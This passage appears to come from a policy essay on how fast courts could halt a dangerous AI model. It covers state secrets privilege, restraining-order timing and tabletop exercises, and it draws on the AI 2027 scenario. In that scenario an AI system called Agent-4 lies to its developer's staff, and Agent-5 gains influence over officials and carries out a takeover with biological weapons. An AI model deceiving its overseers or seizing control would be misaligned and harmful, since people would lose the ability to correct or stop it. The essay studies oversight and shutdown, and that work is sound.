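The second is a particular threat here. A job applicant once accused the FBI of rejecting him because of his father's politics. The bureau said it had a lawful reason that it could not reveal. An appeals court read the evidence privately, agreed, and ended the case. OpenBrain could likewise say that classified tests show Agent-4 is under control. If a judge agreed that the tests were secret and gave OpenBrain a valid defense, California would lose without seeing them.

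The privilege could still apply after the leak. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court held that it can cover classified information that seems to be public, if the government has never confirmed it. California would reply that a company's finding that its own product lies to its staff is not a military secret. That seems right for most of the memo, and the judge could black out any passages about weapons. But some judges distrust redaction, because a foreign intelligence service can piece together a secret from details that look harmless individually.

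Disputes over the privilege can take years. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, a trial judge accepted the government's claim in 2012 and dismissed a lawsuit by people who said the FBI had spied on them illegally. The Supreme Court ruled more than nine years later, in March 2022. It decided only that a surveillance law had not displaced the privilege and sent the remaining questions back to the appeals court.

The table has no row for state secrets because the claim wouldn't add a fixed number of days to T. It adds none if the judge keeps Agent-4 off during the dispute, but if the judge dismisses the case, the court doesn't halt Agent-4 within any window in the scenario. This is another reason for the state to seek a TRO at once, while it can rely on sworn statements it already has and the government is still preparing its claim.

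Congress could give judges a procedure for classified evidence in AI cases. The 2018 supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic already lets the government show such evidence to the judges alone. Elsea and Liu warn that, after *Fazaga*, a procedure like this may leave the state secrets privilege intact, so Congress would have to say expressly that the procedure replaces the privilege.

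### What fourteen days would buy

A two-week TRO can matter because, if AI makes a company's research m times as fast, a 14-day halt delays as much progress as human researchers would make in 14 × m days. OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and about 50 in September, so the halt would delay 140 days of human-pace progress in June and about 700 in September.

| During the 14 days | Days of progress held back at m = 10 | Days held back at m = 50 |
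|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain stops all research at once | 140 | 700 |
| OpenBrain takes five days to stop | 90 | 450 |
| OpenBrain secretly keeps a fifth of the research going | 112 | 560 |

At the September speed, a complete halt would hold back nearly two years of progress, and each day a company delayed obeying would allow 50 days of it. The company could gain time by taking longer than necessary to interpret the order.

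The state's actual request would achieve less, because OpenBrain could go back to Agent-3. If Agent-3 still gave a multiplier of about 25, as it did in August, research would continue at half speed and the order would hold back about 350 days of research progress instead of 700.

These figures also cover only improvements in methods. OpenBrain's models get better partly because the company adds computing power, which AI does not speed up. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore estimate that a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about 5 times as fast, so a complete 14-day halt in June would hold back about 70 days of progress. If AI did not speed up research at all, a 14-day order would hold back 14 days.

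Rivals also reduce the value of a halt, because an order against OpenBrain alone can delay the first dangerous model by no more than OpenBrain's lead. A 14-day TRO would use up nearly a quarter of its two-month lead over DeepCent. In AI Futures Project's scenario with several American competitors, OpenBrain leads two of them by only one month, so the same order would use up almost half of that lead. Since both leads are longer than 14 days, a single TRO would still delay the first dangerous model by about two weeks in either scenario.

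The people studying Agent-4 would still have only 14 days, whatever the multiplier. METR's team took four weeks to investigate OpenAI's agents, a much simpler system, and publish its report. The halt would help mainly by keeping Agent-4 from improving, or finishing the design of Agent-5, while they worked.

### A takeover within hours, and one over years

Four days is far too slow to stop a takeover like the final attack in *AI 2027*, in which most people die within hours of the AI triggering its biological weapons. Even Judge Boasberg's first order took more than eight hours. A court could help only by acting before the attack, for instance by ordering a developer to install a shutdown system and specify who may use it.

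The executive branch can move faster. Perez describes a Commerce Department directive of June 12, 2026, that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. He cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do it. Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on July 1, after training a filter to block the technique that worried the government. The directive disclosed no specific national-security finding, so a judge like Lin might have ruled against it, but it could still have stopped a dangerous model for the days a lawsuit would take. In *AI 2027*, though, the president supports OpenBrain, so the executive branch probably wouldn't issue such an order.

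If a takeover took years, as in the slow part of Christiano's account, even 236 days would be fast enough. The state would have time to lose, appeal and sue again with better evidence, if it could find a company to blame. But a long wait before anyone gets hurt doesn't guarantee that a court could help. In *AI 2027*, a judge could do little between the loss of control and the attack because Agent-5 already advises most of the people who would have to carry out the order.

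### Exercises and studies that include courts

Published exercises on AI emergencies mostly leave judges out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, a research organization that advises governments. In the exercise's scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and power systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it. All the players play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president, so nobody plays a judge.

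Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected systems, but they doubted that the government could do so on a large scale. They expected to need help from the companies that build and run those systems. Two groups raised concerns about civil rights or security when discussing building shutdown switches into products. Those concerns could easily end up in court, and so could a company's refusal to help.

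Other exercises assign similar roles. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which about four teams represent governments and other leading players in the AI race. In the game, governments that fear they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants represent foreign governments and agencies such as the CIA and the State Department.

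Adding judges to a war game would not be difficult. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites five exercises about the abuse of presidential power. Their 175 participants included former governors and state attorneys general, and some participants played the judiciary and state governments.

Perez gives courts a small role. He assumes that they usually act after the harm, need someone to bring a claim, and are "least equipped of all" against a catastrophe that moves faster than they can. That is a fair description of the takeover within hours, but it is too pessimistic about the month or more after OpenBrain's leak, when a prepared attorney general could get a ruling in days.

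His stronger point is that an order is useless if nobody can carry it out. He had two language models classify some 1,200 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. Where someone might have stopped it, they usually lacked the technical means in incidents involving AI agents, and mostly lacked the legal authority in cases of economic and social harm. These results are rough because language models make classification errors. He proposes that developers keep a working way to stop their systems at every site, and that regulators and independent evaluators get an enforceable right to the evidence. Both would shorten the time to an effective halt, the first by reducing C and the second by reducing L and P.

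RAND could test much of this without making its exercise longer. In the week between the exercise's two turns, a state could win a temporary restraining order against a developer, or a company could win one against the shutdown the players just recommended.
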